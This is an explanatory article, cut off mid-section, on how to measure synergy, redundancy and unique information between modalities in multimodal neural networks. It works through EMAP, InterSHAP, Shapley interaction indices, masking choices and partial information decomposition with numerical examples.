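# Measuring interaction between modalities in neural networks: synergy, redundancy and uniqueness

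## What it means for two modalities to interact

A multimodal neural network takes in more than one kind of data, such as an image and a question about it. The two inputs interact when the network's output depends on their combination, and not only on each one separately. This dependence is hard to measure because a network that combines its inputs can give exactly the same answers as a network that ignores one of them.

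A vision-language model accepts images and text and produces text or a score for how well the two match. Suppose someone gives one a photograph of a living room and asks for the color of the chair next to the blue couch, and it correctly answers "purple". The model may have located the couch in the image and then the chair beside it. It may instead have output a prominent color in the picture, regardless of the question. Or it may have relied on the wording and the list of answer options, without using the picture. The answer alone does not reveal which of these happened. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives this question as an example of one that people cannot answer from the image alone or the text alone. That describes the question, and a model can still answer it correctly by luck or by a shortcut.

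### Modalities, fusion and masking

A modality is a kind of input to a model. Images and text are the most familiar pair, but RNA and protein measurements from the same cell are also two modalities, as are a recording of a spoken sentence and its transcript.

Networks differ in where the modalities meet. Wenderoth, Hemker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Models*, distinguish three designs:

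- Early fusion joins the data at the input. The RNA and protein readings enter the network as one long list of numbers.
- Intermediate fusion processes each modality separately at first and merges the results inside the network.
- Late fusion runs a separate model on each modality and combines only the outputs, for instance by averaging the probability of a disease according to a scan and according to the doctor's notes.

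A network's design limits which functions it can compute but doesn't determine which one it computes. Averaging one output from each modality gives an additive model, whose output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single modality. For example, a program might rate social media posts by giving up to three points for the photo and up to two for the caption, then adding them. A better photo raises the total by the same amount whatever the caption. If the photo's points count double when the caption is funny, the program is no longer additive. A model's interaction effect is the part of its output that no sum of single-modality functions can reproduce.

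Early fusion does not guarantee that a model's output depends on an interaction between modalities. Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, note that a linear model is additive even when it receives image and text features joined into one list. They add that a network capable of learning interactions won't necessarily do so, particularly where simpler patterns are enough.

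To find out what a model does without one of its inputs, researchers usually mask that input, which means replacing it with a blank, an average, noise or the value from another example. A chest X-ray, for instance, might be replaced with a black image, the mean of all X-rays in the dataset or another patient's X-ray. With masking, researchers don't have to train a new model on the remaining modality.

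None of these is guaranteed to be neutral, and neither is leaving the image out. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) sent questions about images to leading models of late 2025 without attaching the images. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. They also performed markedly worse when the prompt acknowledged that there was no image and told them to guess than when it didn't mention the missing image. A model's accuracy without the image therefore depends on the prompt.

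### Entropy, mutual information and the target

Some measures of interaction treat the model's output as a function of its inputs. Others measure the information that the inputs carry about a target, which can be the true label or the model's own prediction. If a patient has pneumonia and the model's output is "healthy", the two targets differ, and the X-ray may be highly informative about one but not the other. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, use the label as the target to describe a dataset and the predictions to describe a model.

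Entropy is the amount of uncertainty about a variable, measured in bits. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability $p$ times $\log_2(1/p)$. The result of a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an answer that is equally likely to be any of four options has an entropy of 2 bits. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only about 0.47 bits, because its result is mostly predictable.

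Mutual information is the average amount by which knowing one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose a question has four equally likely answers, and its text always rules out two of them and leaves the other two equally likely. The entropy of the answer falls from 2 bits to 1, so the text has 1 bit of mutual information with the answer. An image that is independent of the answer has zero mutual information with it.

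### Three one-bit tasks

Three small tasks show how the same amount of information can be spread over two inputs in different ways. In each task, the image, the text and the target, which is the true answer, are single bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| Task | Image alone | Text alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are copies of the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The image is a copy of the answer, the text is an unrelated coin toss | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
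| The answer is the exclusive-or of two unrelated bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1 bit |

When both inputs are copies of the answer, the information is redundant because either modality alone supplies it. When only the image matches the answer, the information is unique to the image.

The exclusive-or (XOR) of an image bit and a text bit is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. Either bit alone leaves both answers equally likely, but the two together determine the answer. Information available only from the modalities together is called synergy. No additive model can represent XOR, because changing the image bit from 0 to 1 raises the answer when the text bit is 0 and lowers it when the text bit is 1, whereas in a sum the change would have the same effect in both cases.

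*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (Griffith and Koch, 2012) illustrates the same ideas with small binary circuits. In its circuit for unique information, the target has two bits and each input supplies a different one. Two copies of the same input would also provide 1 bit each, so equal amounts of information don't imply redundancy. Distinguishing the two cases in general requires a method such as partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer (2010) introduced in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*.

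Real questions fall into the same categories, though less cleanly. Zhang and colleagues had people answer benchmark questions with either the image or the question hidden and the answer options always visible. One item asks for the capital of Wyoming and includes a map with Wyoming highlighted. Someone who knows the capitals can answer from either the map or the question, so the two are redundant. Another item asks what shoes a man is wearing, with options ranging from black leather boots to blue flip flops. Only the photograph shows which is right, so the information is unique to the image. Their example of synergy is a question about the chair next to the blue couch, because the room contains several colored objects and only the question identifies the relevant one.

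A model can usually answer a question about the color of a sidewalk from the text alone, because sidewalks are usually gray. If the photograph shows a sidewalk painted blue, the answer inferred from the text would be wrong. Mutual information is an average over a whole collection of examples, so whether the text suffices depends on how many painted sidewalks the collection contains.

### Data, model and performance

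The word "interaction" gets used for the answers to three different questions:

- What do the data require? This concerns the inputs and the true label, and no model comes into it.
- What does the trained model compute? This concerns how its output changes with its inputs, whether or not the output is correct.
- What does the model's accuracy gain from combining the inputs? This concerns only those interaction effects that turn wrong answers into right ones, or right ones into wrong ones.

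It is easy to construct a case where the answers diverge. Suppose the wording of a yes-or-no question always gives the answer away, and the image, which is either bright or dark, is irrelevant. A trained model outputs the following probabilities of "yes":

| | Bright image | Dark image |
|---|---|---|
| Wording points to yes | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Wording points to no | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The text alone determines the correct answer, but the model still combines both inputs. A bright image raises the probability of "yes" by 0.3 under one wording and lowers it by 0.3 under the other, which no sum of a text part and an image part can do. This interaction does not improve accuracy. The model answers "yes" whenever the probability exceeds one half, so it is always right, and it would still always be right if the image were averaged out, leaving probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for the two wordings.

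Redundant data allow even more of this. When the image bit and the text bit always agree, a network can get every answer right by copying the image bit, by copying the text bit, or by outputting 1 only if both bits are 1. Only the third method combines the inputs. The three methods give different outputs only when the bits disagree, which never happens in the data.

A trained network can have a large interaction score even when interaction barely improves its performance. Wenderoth and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with two modalities of about 100 features each. They measured interaction with their score InterSHAP, which gives the share of a model's output attributed to interaction effects. It was 38.6% on data where both modalities contained the same information, and 57.8% on random data, where no way of combining the inputs could help. They also applied EMAP, Hessel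 and Lee's procedure, which replaces a model's outputs with their closest additive approximation and compares performance before and after. Removing interaction this way lowered F1 (a measure of classification performance, here out of 100) by 1.8 points on the redundant data and 0.6 on the random data. The finding doesn't depend on the exact InterSHAP shares, which deserve some caution because nobody knows the right value for these networks.

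Conversely, a model may do little to combine modalities even when the data require it. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) examines models that take in video and audio, using questions written to require both. Most of the information the two streams provided about the models' own decisions was unique to one stream, more often video, and synergy was small.

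### Why accuracy and importance scores are not enough

The most obvious test is to remove the image and see whether accuracy drops. On many benchmarks it drops surprisingly little. *MMGist* (2026) reports that five models given only the text of each question averaged 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, which covers college-level subjects. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks when the images were removed. They also trained a fairly small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it outscored radiologists and all the leading multimodal models on the held-out test questions.

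High accuracy on such a benchmark can't establish that a model combines image and text. These results also don't establish that a model ignores the image when it has one, because the model may use the image to reach an answer it would have reached anyway, as with the map of Wyoming.

In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), a benchmark whose questions depend on the image, removing the image lowered the accuracy of the open models tested by 34 to 61 percentage points on the basic version of each question. These drops show that the image mattered. They don't show whether the models combined it with the text, because accuracy would also collapse on questions like the one about the man's shoes, where the image supplies the decisive information by itself.

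A network that can represent interactions may beat an additive model for other reasons, although such a result is often taken as evidence that the interactions are responsible. Hessel and Lee tested this inference on seven image-and-text classification tasks. In one of them, judging the sentiment of Twitter posts, an additive linear model reached 76.1% accuracy and the best interactive model reached 80.9%. When they removed the interaction effects from the better model's predictions, it still scored 80.7%, so nearly all of its advantage came from making better use of each modality separately. In six of the seven tasks, removing the interactions had essentially no effect on performance. Hessel and Lee do not conclude that the tasks themselves need no cross-modal reasoning, since they tested only particular models and datasets, and better models might find interactions that these missed.

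Importance scores measure how much each part of the input contributes to a model's prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. A method that assigns these scores is called an explainer. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) describes a model that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray and the accompanying notes. The explainer produces a heatmap that marks hazy regions of the lung, and it highlights the word "cough" in the notes. Both look medically sensible, but they are compatible with a model that weighs the two signs together and with one that relies on the word "cough" alone.

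Importance scores can hide an interaction even when they divide credit fairly. Suppose model A adds half a point for haze on the X-ray and half a point for a cough, while model B gives one full point if both signs are present and nothing otherwise. For a patient with both signs, each model outputs 1. A fair way to divide that credit is to introduce the signs one at a time, in both possible orders, and average what each contributes. In model A, each sign contributes one half in either order. In model B, each sign contributes nothing when it comes first and the full point when it comes second, so its average is also one half. The importance scores are identical, although A is additive and B is not. The difference appears only when one sign is masked and the other is left in place. A's output then falls to one half and B's to zero.

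## Interaction as a departure from additivity

Masking separates the two pneumonia models, and a single number can express the difference between them. Let $v$ stand for a model's output with both modalities present, with only one of them, or with neither. The interaction effect for that input is

$$\Delta = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first}) - v(\text{second}) + v(\text{neither})$$

This is a second difference, meaning a difference between two differences. The first modality adds $v(\text{both}) - v(\text{second})$ when the second is present and $v(\text{first}) - v(\text{neither})$ when the second is masked. Subtracting the latter from the former gives $\Delta$. In model A, which adds half a point for haze and half a point for a cough, $\Delta$ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0 = 0. In model B, which gives a full point only if both signs are present, $\Delta$ is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1.

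If $\Delta$ is zero for every pair of inputs, the model is additive, because rearranging the equation gives the output as a sum of single-modality terms. A zero for one pair is not enough to show additivity. Conversely, an additive model always gives zero, provided that the replacement for a masked modality doesn't depend on the modality left in place.

Besides the output for one example, $v$ can measure how much the outputs vary across examples or how well the model performs (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024, *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*). These choices can lead to different conclusions about the same model. For example, the yes-or-no model with bright and dark images has an accuracy of 1 with both inputs or with the wording alone, and 0.5 with the image alone or with neither. The second difference in accuracy is therefore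 1 − 1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0, even though the second difference in the model's output is not zero.

### Main effects and interaction effects

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, splits a function into a constant, a main effect for each input and an interaction effect for each combination of inputs. For a text $t$ and an image $x$, the split is

$$f(t,x) = f_0 + f_T(t) + f_X(x) + f_{TX}(t,x)$$

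The constant $f_0$ is the average output over all texts and images. The main effect of a text is its average output over all images, minus $f_0$, and the main effect of an image is its average over all texts, minus $f_0$. The interaction effect is whatever remains. Here are the yes-or-no model's probabilities of "yes" again, with their averages:

| | Bright image | Dark image | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
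| Wording points to yes | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Wording points to no | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The wording has a main effect of +0.25 or −0.25. The image has no main effect, since both kinds of image average 0.5. For a bright image with a wording that points to yes, the constant and the main effects add up to 0.75, and the remaining 0.15 is the interaction effect. The interaction effect is −0.15 if either the image or the wording is changed, and +0.15 if both are.

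The second difference gives the same number. If masking a modality means averaging over its possible values, then $\Delta$ for the top left cell is 0.9 − 0.75 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.15. Fumagalli and colleagues show that this holds in general, so the second difference of the output for one example is the functional ANOVA interaction effect at that example.

When the inputs are statistically independent, the variance of the output is also the sum of the variances of the effects. In the table, the wording's main effect has a variance of 0.0625 and the interaction has a variance of 0.0225, so the interaction makes up about 26% of the total. When the inputs are correlated, the effects can be correlated with each other, and their variances no longer add up to the total.

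### EMAP step by step

EMAP, short for empirical multimodally-additive projection, applies this split to a trained classifier and a set of labeled examples. Hessel and Lee apply it to the model's logits, the scores that a classifier computes before converting them to probabilities. For $N$ pairs of text and image, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on every text with every image, including pairs that don't belong together. This gives $N^2$ scores.
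2. For each text, average its scores over all images.
3. For each image, average its scores over all texts.
4. Average all $N^2$ scores to get the grand mean.
5. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the grand mean.
6. Compare the accuracy of these new scores with that of the original ones.

The subtraction in step 5 is necessary because both averages include the grand mean. Hessel and Lee work through an example with three pairs and two classes, where a positive score favors one class and a negative score the other:

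| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | −1.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.40 |
| Text 2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 1.63 |
| Text 3 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.20 | 1.07 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

The real pairs lie on the diagonal, with scores of −1.3, 3.0 and 0.7. EMAP replaces the first score with −0.40 + 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.8, and the other two with 2.1 and 0.5.

Hessel and Lee prove that no other additive function has a smaller sum of squared differences from the original scores over all $N^2$ pairs. The final scores are unique, but the text and image parts are not, since a constant can be moved from one to the other without changing their sum. The number of model runs grows with the square of the number of examples, so when the full set is too large, they suggest repeating the procedure on random samples of about 500 examples, which still takes 250,000 runs per sample.

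In the three-pair example, EMAP removes interaction effects of −0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, but each score stays on the same side of zero, so the classifier gives the same three answers and its accuracy does not fall. This can happen even when the interaction is as strong as in model B. If the two signs are independent and each occurs half the time, the additive approximation of model B is 0.75 when both signs are present, 0.25 when one is and −0.25 when neither is. With a threshold of one half, this approximation reproduces all of model B's answers.

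Hessel and Lee found that additive scores can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of one text bit and one image bit, all except XOR and its opposite. With three bits per modality, however, additive scores could not perfectly reproduce any of more than 5 million randomly sampled logical functions. A drop in accuracy under EMAP is therefore good evidence that the model's accuracy depends on interaction. If accuracy does not drop, this shows only that the interaction effects do not improve accuracy on those examples.

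SHAPE, which Hu, Li and Zhou introduced in 2022, also measures interaction through performance. It masks modalities in different combinations and estimates how much their cooperation adds to a score such as F1. A negative value means that the modalities together achieve less than expected from their separate contributions. SHAPE needs labeled data but works with more than two modalities.

### The Shapley interaction index and InterSHAP

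The fair division of credit between haze and cough, which averages each sign's contribution over every order of introducing them, is known as the Shapley value. The Shapley interaction index does something similar for pairs. For modalities $i$ and $j$ in a set $M$ of $m$ modalities, it is

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-2)!}{(m-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(S)$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}(S)$ is the second difference for $i$ and $j$ when the modalities in $S$ are present and all others are masked. With only two modalities, there is nothing to average over, so the index equals $\Delta$.

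InterSHAP turns the index into a percentage. Wenderoth and colleagues divide $I_{ij}$ into two equal halves, $\phi_{ij}$ and $\phi_{ji}$. They then subtract the interactions from each modality's Shapley value $\phi_i$ to get what the modality contributes by itself:

$$\phi_{ii} = \phi_i - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi_{ij}$$

The score for a single example $a$ is the interactions' share of all these terms, in absolute value:

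$$\text{InterSHAP}_a = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} |\phi_{ij}^{(a)}|}{\sum_{i,j} |\phi_{ij}^{(a)}|}$$

The global score for a dataset of $N$ examples averages each term over the examples before taking the absolute value:

$$\Phi_{ij} = \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{a=1}^{N} \phi_{ij}^{(a)}\right|, \qquad \text{InterSHAP} = \frac{\sum_{i \neq j} \Phi_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} \Phi_{ij}}$$

Suppose a model outputs 0 with both modalities masked, 0.4 with the first alone, 0.6 with the second alone and 1.05 with both. The second difference is 1.05 − 0.4 − 0.6 + 0 = 0.05, so $\phi_{12}$ and $\phi_{21}$ are 0.025 each. The first modality adds 0.4 if it comes first and 0.45 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.425. The second modality's Shapley value is 0.625. Subtracting 0.025 from each leaves 0.4 and 0.6, and InterSHAP is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

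These numbers come from Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, who adapted the score to models that predict the survival of brain tumor patients from tissue images and gene expression. They arrive at 2.4%. The discrepancy comes from mixing two ways of dividing up the output:

| Calculation | First modality | Second modality | Interaction | Share |
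|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterSHAP's original formulas | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 4.8% |
| Swift and colleagues' printed example | 0.425 | 0.600 | 0.025 | 2.4% |
| Swift and colleagues' own formulas | 0.425 | 0.625 | 0.025 | 2.3% |

The printed example uses a Shapley value for the first modality, but for the second it uses what remains after subtracting the interaction. It also includes only half of the second difference. The three terms still add up to 1.05, so the mistake is easy to overlook. The printed formulas don't match InterSHAP either, because Shapley values already contain the interaction and the formulas add half of it again.

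The choice of formula matters more when interaction is strong. If neither modality changes the output alone but the two together raise it from 0 to 1, InterSHAP is 100%, whereas the printed formulas give 33%. Swift and colleagues nevertheless report 99.7% on synthetic XOR data, so their software may follow the original definition, in which case the error affects only the description and the example. Otherwise, the low percentages they report for their tumor models are roughly half of what InterSHAP would give.

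InterSHAP's global and per-example scores can also differ greatly. Suppose the yes-or-no model's output is the probability of whichever answer it gives. The interaction effect is then +0.15 for each bright image and −0.15 for each dark one, while the wording always contributes 0.25 and the image contributes nothing by itself. The per-example score is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%, for every question. But if half of the images are bright, the interaction effects average to zero and the global score is 0%.

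Wenderoth and colleagues deliberately let opposite effects cancel so that random errors from masking don't inflate the score. As a result, the global score can be zero even when every example has interaction. Swift and colleagues' formula adds up absolute values over all patients before dividing, so their dataset score avoids this problem, but it isn't comparable with the original global score.

### The scale of the output

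Whether a model is additive depends on the scale used for its output. A classifier's probability $p$ can also be expressed as log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, which are zero at a probability of one half and have no upper or lower limit. Suppose each modality by itself raises the log-odds from 0 to 2, and the two together raise them to 4:

| | Neither | First alone | Second alone | Both | Second difference |
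|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The model is additive on the log-odds scale but not on the probability scale. Each modality alone raises the probability by 0.38, but adding the second raises it by only 0.10 more because it is already close to 1. InterSHAP is 0% for the log-odds and about 27% for the probabilities.

A model can also be additive in probability but not in log-odds. Consider a late-fusion model that averages two probabilities, one from the image and one from the text. If each modality, when present, raises its own probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the average is 0.5 with neither modality, 0.7 with either one alone and 0.9 with both, which is additive. The corresponding log-odds are about 0, 0.85 and 2.20, with a second difference of 0.50.

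Hessel and Lee's procedure uses logits, and Wenderoth and colleagues use the probability of the most likely class. The two methods can therefore give different results for the same model only because their scales differ. Swift and colleagues faced the same choice for survival models, which compute a log-risk and then exponentiate it to get a relative risk. They used the log-risk because exponentiating turns sums into products. For example, log-risks of 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 are additive, but the corresponding relative risks of 1, 1.49, 1.82 and 2.72 have a second difference of 0.40.

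There is a good argument for using log-odds in classification. If two pieces of evidence are independent given the answer, a model should combine them by adding their effects on the log-odds, which requires no interaction on that scale. Probabilities are still better for explaining the number that a user sees.

Some interactions remain under any rescaling that preserves the order of the outputs. In the yes-or-no model, the effect of a bright image reverses with the wording. Such a rescaling keeps this reversal, so it can't make the model additive. The same is true of XOR. When each modality always changes the output in the same direction and only the size of the change varies, an interaction may be an artifact of the scale, so it's worth computing the score on both scales before drawing a conclusion.

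### Masking and correlated inputs

Researchers have three main ways of filling in a masked modality:

- **Baseline masking** inserts a fixed value, such as a black image or a vector of zeros.
- **Marginal masking** averages over values from the whole dataset, regardless of the other modality. EMAP does this when it pairs each text with every image.
- **Conditional masking** averages only over values that occur together with the modality left in place. For a caption about a dog, the replacement images would be pictures that could have that caption.

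The choice of masking can matter a lot, as the yes-or-no model shows. For a bright image and a wording that points to yes, marginal masking gave an interaction effect of 0.15. Baseline masking, with a dark image and a wording that points to no as the fixed baselines, gives 0.9 − 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.6, four times as large. If the example's own image is dark, baseline masking replaces it with an identical one, so the interaction effect is zero. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, warn that this mistake is easy to make with inputs that have only a few possible values.

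Swift and colleagues measured the effect of masking in a trained network. For one of their tumor models, the interaction score was 3.03% when they replaced a masked modality with its average, 3.51% with another patient's data, and 12.13% with zeros. They attribute the higher score to inputs unlike anything in the data, and conclude that high scores in other work should be checked for the same problem. It may also affect *Diagnosing the Compositional Knowledge of Vision Language Models from a Game-Theoretic View* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), which uses the same kind of difference for parts of images and captions and replaces masked parts with zeros.

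Marginal and conditional masking agree when the modalities are independent, but in real data they rarely are. Take again the data in which an image bit and a text bit always agree, with each value equally common. One network copies the image bit, one averages the two bits, and one outputs 1 only if both bits are 1. Only the last has an interaction effect. When both bits are 1, the second differences are:

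| Network | Marginal masking | Conditional masking |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the image bit | 0 | −0.5 |
| Averages the two bits | 0 | −0.5 |
| Outputs 1 only if both bits are 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

Marginal masking distinguishes the third network from the others because it includes inputs whose text and image bits don't match. With conditional masking, a text bit of 1 always comes with an image bit of 1, so masking either bit leaves the output at 1. The second difference is then 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for all three networks, including the one that ignores the text. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same result for linear functions of correlated variables, where the interaction effect is zero with baseline or marginal masking and generally non-zero with conditional masking.

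Enouen and Liu favor conditional masking, because the alternatives test models on unrealistic inputs and emphasize the model's algebra over the statistics of the data. Hessel and Lee follow earlier statisticians in favoring marginal averages. Marginal masking seems better for finding out what a trained model computes, because conditional masking can report an interaction in a network that uses only one of its inputs. But marginal masking runs the model on mismatched pairs, where the model's behavior may be erratic and irrelevant to its normal use. Conditional masking describes how the model's outputs relate to the inputs it will actually receive, but it mixes the model's interactions with the correlations in the data.

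### What a negative value can mean

A negative second difference means that each modality adds less when the other is present. The simplest case is a model that outputs 1 if it detects haze, a cough or both. For a patient with both, the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Either finding alone is enough for an output of 1, so it's natural to call them redundant, as Swift and colleagues do when they interpret negative values. They refer to negative InterSHAP values, but their formula takes absolute values, so only the interaction term inside it can be negative.

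However, a negative sign doesn't establish redundancy. XOR outputs 0 when both bits are 1, so its second difference from a baseline of zeros is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, yet XOR of independent bits is a case of synergy. Measuring on the probability scale can also produce a negative value, as it did for the model with additive log-odds.

The sign of an interaction effect depends on which answer's probability is measured. In a two-class problem, the probability of "no" is 1 minus the probability of "yes", so an interaction effect of +0.15 on "yes" is an effect of −0.15 on "no" in the same model.

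Enouen and Liu propose a more informative test for correlated inputs. They compute the interaction effect with conditional masking and measure its covariance with the model's output across the dataset. They call the interaction synergistic if the covariance is positive and redundant if it is negative. In the example of the matching bits, the interaction effect is −0.5 when the output is 1 and +0.5 when the output is 0, so the covariance is negative and the interaction counts as redundant. For XOR with independent bits, the covariance is positive and the interaction counts as synergistic. Swapping the "yes" and "no" outputs reverses the direction of both the effect and the output, so the covariance stays the same.

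This use of "redundant" is still narrower than the everyday one. If the inputs are independent, the covariance can't be negative, so even the model that needs only either haze or a cough would count as synergistic when those two signs are independent.

### Three or more modalities

Three modalities together can have an effect that no pair produces. For example, an alarm might output 1 if a camera, a microphone and a written log all indicate a break-in, and 0 otherwise. With the log masked, the camera and the microphone have no effect, either separately or together. With the log present, their second difference is 1. A measure computed only on pairs, with everything else masked, would miss this interaction.

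The Shapley interaction index averages over both situations and gives each pair a value of one half. The three pairs total 1.5, which is more than the alarm's output. InterSHAP compensates by assigning −1/6 to each modality alone, but it then takes absolute values. The interactions' share becomes 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 75%, although the alarm depends only on interaction. For the same kind of alarm with four inputs, the share would be 67%. Wenderoth and colleagues acknowledge that the index captures interactions between pairs and may not fully capture more complex ones. They don't rule out this limitation as a cause of the lower scores they found on synthetic data with three and four modalities.

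InterSHAP can even miss a three-way interaction altogether. Suppose a model outputs 0 with no modality, 0.5 with any one, 0.5 with any two and 1 with all three. The second difference for each pair is −0.5 when the third modality is masked and +0.5 when it is present. These average to zero, so InterSHAP is 0% even though the model is not additive.

Wenderoth and colleagues suggest two alternatives, the Shapley-Taylor index and Faith-Shap. Unlike the Shapley interaction index, both require the values for single modalities and pairs to add up to the total change in output. They differ in how they distribute effects that involve more than two inputs.

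The Shapley-Taylor index, introduced by Sundararajan, Dhamdhere and Agarwal in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019), gives each single modality only the effect it has when all the others are masked. When the index stops at pairs, it divides all larger interactions among the pairs. In the alarm example, each pair gets one third and each single modality gets zero. This describes the alarm fairly, but the index does not describe every model as well. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar object in *Faith-Shap* (2022) that it leaves out how a single input behaves in larger groups.

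Faith-Shap finds the values for single inputs and pairs whose sums best approximate the model's output across all possible maskings, with an exact match when everything is present and when everything is masked. Tsai and colleagues compare the methods on a team of 11 people. Each person contributes 1 unit to a task that needs at least two people, and each pair reduces the team's output by 0.1 units on average through poor cooperation. An intuitive value for the interaction between two people is therefore about −0.1. Faith-Shap gives −0.091, the Shapley interaction index gives zero, and the Shapley-Taylor index gives +0.1, which has the opposite sign.

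Faith-Shap loses its advantage when there are exactly three modalities. When limited to pairs, it assigns one half to each pair in the alarm and −1/6 to each modality, as InterSHAP does. It also assigns zero to every pair in the model that InterSHAP misses. Replacing the index would therefore not solve the problem for three modalities, the most common case beyond two. Both alternatives also require choosing a masking method. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) shows that some of the Shapley-Taylor index's formal guarantees hold with marginal masking but fail with conditional masking.

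A better solution for three modalities is to compute the three-way effect separately:

$$\Delta_{123} = v_{123} - v_{12} - v_{13} - v_{23} + v_1 + v_2 + v_3 - v_{\emptyset}$$

The subscripts list the modalities that are present. The result is 1 for both the alarm and the model with an InterSHAP of 0%. Calculating it requires no extra model runs, since InterSHAP already uses all eight combinations of present and masked modalities. The number of combinations doubles with each added modality and reaches 1,024 for ten, but most multimodal models have far fewer than ten modalities.

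## Redundant, unique and synergistic information

The second difference works for information as well as for outputs. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the two modalities and $Y$ the target. If $v$ is the mutual information between the target and whichever modalities are present, then $v(\text{neither})$ is zero and the second difference becomes

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) - I(X_1;Y) - I(X_2;Y)$$

McGill introduced this quantity in 1954 as interaction information. It is positive when the two modalities together provide more information than the sum of what each provides alone, and negative when they provide less. For the three one-bit tasks, it is +1 for XOR, −1 when both inputs are copies of the answer, and 0 when only the image matches the answer. Some authors reverse the sign and call the result co-information, so their positive values indicate redundancy.

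### Why one signed number is not enough

Two example tasks use online listings for shirts. In the first, the photo shows whether the shirt is red or blue, the text states whether it is small or large, and the target is the color and the size. In the second, the photo and the text both give the color, and each also gives a brand, A or B. The target is the color and whether the two brands match. All of these properties are independent, and the two values of each are equally likely.

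| Target | Photo alone | Text alone | Both | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Color and size | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |
| Color and whether the brands match | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0 |

In the second task, the color is redundant, and whether the brands match is synergistic because it is an XOR. The one bit of redundancy and one bit of synergy cancel. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) uses an abstract version of this task. The first task seems to involve neither redundancy nor synergy, yet its three mutual informations are the same as the second task's, so no formula based on them alone can tell the two tasks apart.

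With three modalities, the sign of interaction information no longer distinguishes synergy from redundancy. Williams and Beer compare a purely synergistic target, the XOR of three independent bits, with a purely redundant target that all three modalities copy. Interaction information is +1 bit in both cases.

### Three equations and four unknowns

Partial information decomposition (PID) keeps redundancy and synergy apart. It divides the information about the target into redundancy $R$, a unique part for each modality, $U_1$ and $U_2$, and synergy $S$. The parts have to add up to the mutual informations. What the first modality provides alone is its unique part and the redundancy, so $U_1 + R = I(X_1;Y)$. For the second modality, $U_2 + R = I(X_2;Y)$. The two modalities together provide all four parts:

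$$S + R + U_1 + U_2 = I(X_1,X_2;Y)$$

Subtracting the first two equations from the third shows that interaction information equals $S - R$, so equal amounts of synergy and redundancy cancel.

The right-hand sides are ordinary mutual informations, so only the four parts are unknown, but three equations can't determine them. For example, adding 0.1 bits to both $R$ and $S$ and subtracting 0.1 bits from both unique parts turns one solution into another. Defining any one part determines the other three.

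Requiring that no part be negative narrows the choice, but often not by much. Take model B, which computes the logical function AND, outputting 1 only if a patient has both haze on the X-ray and a cough. Suppose the two signs are independent and each occurs half the time. The output is then 1 for a quarter of patients, so its entropy is 0.811 bits, all of which the two signs together provide. Without haze, the output is always 0, and with haze, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Knowing about the haze therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average and provides 0.311 bits, and the same is true of the cough.

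Interaction information is 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 = 0.189 bits. Redundancy can be anything from 0 to 0.311 bits, and synergy is always 0.189 bits larger, so synergy could make up from 23% to 62% of the 0.811 bits. *On extractable shared information* (2017) describes such bounds as crude. Finding exact values within them requires a further definition.

### Williams and Beer's definition

Williams and Beer define redundancy. For each possible value $y$ of the target, they compute how much a modality reduces the surprise of that value on average, where the surprise of an event with probability $p$ is $\log_2(1/p)$:

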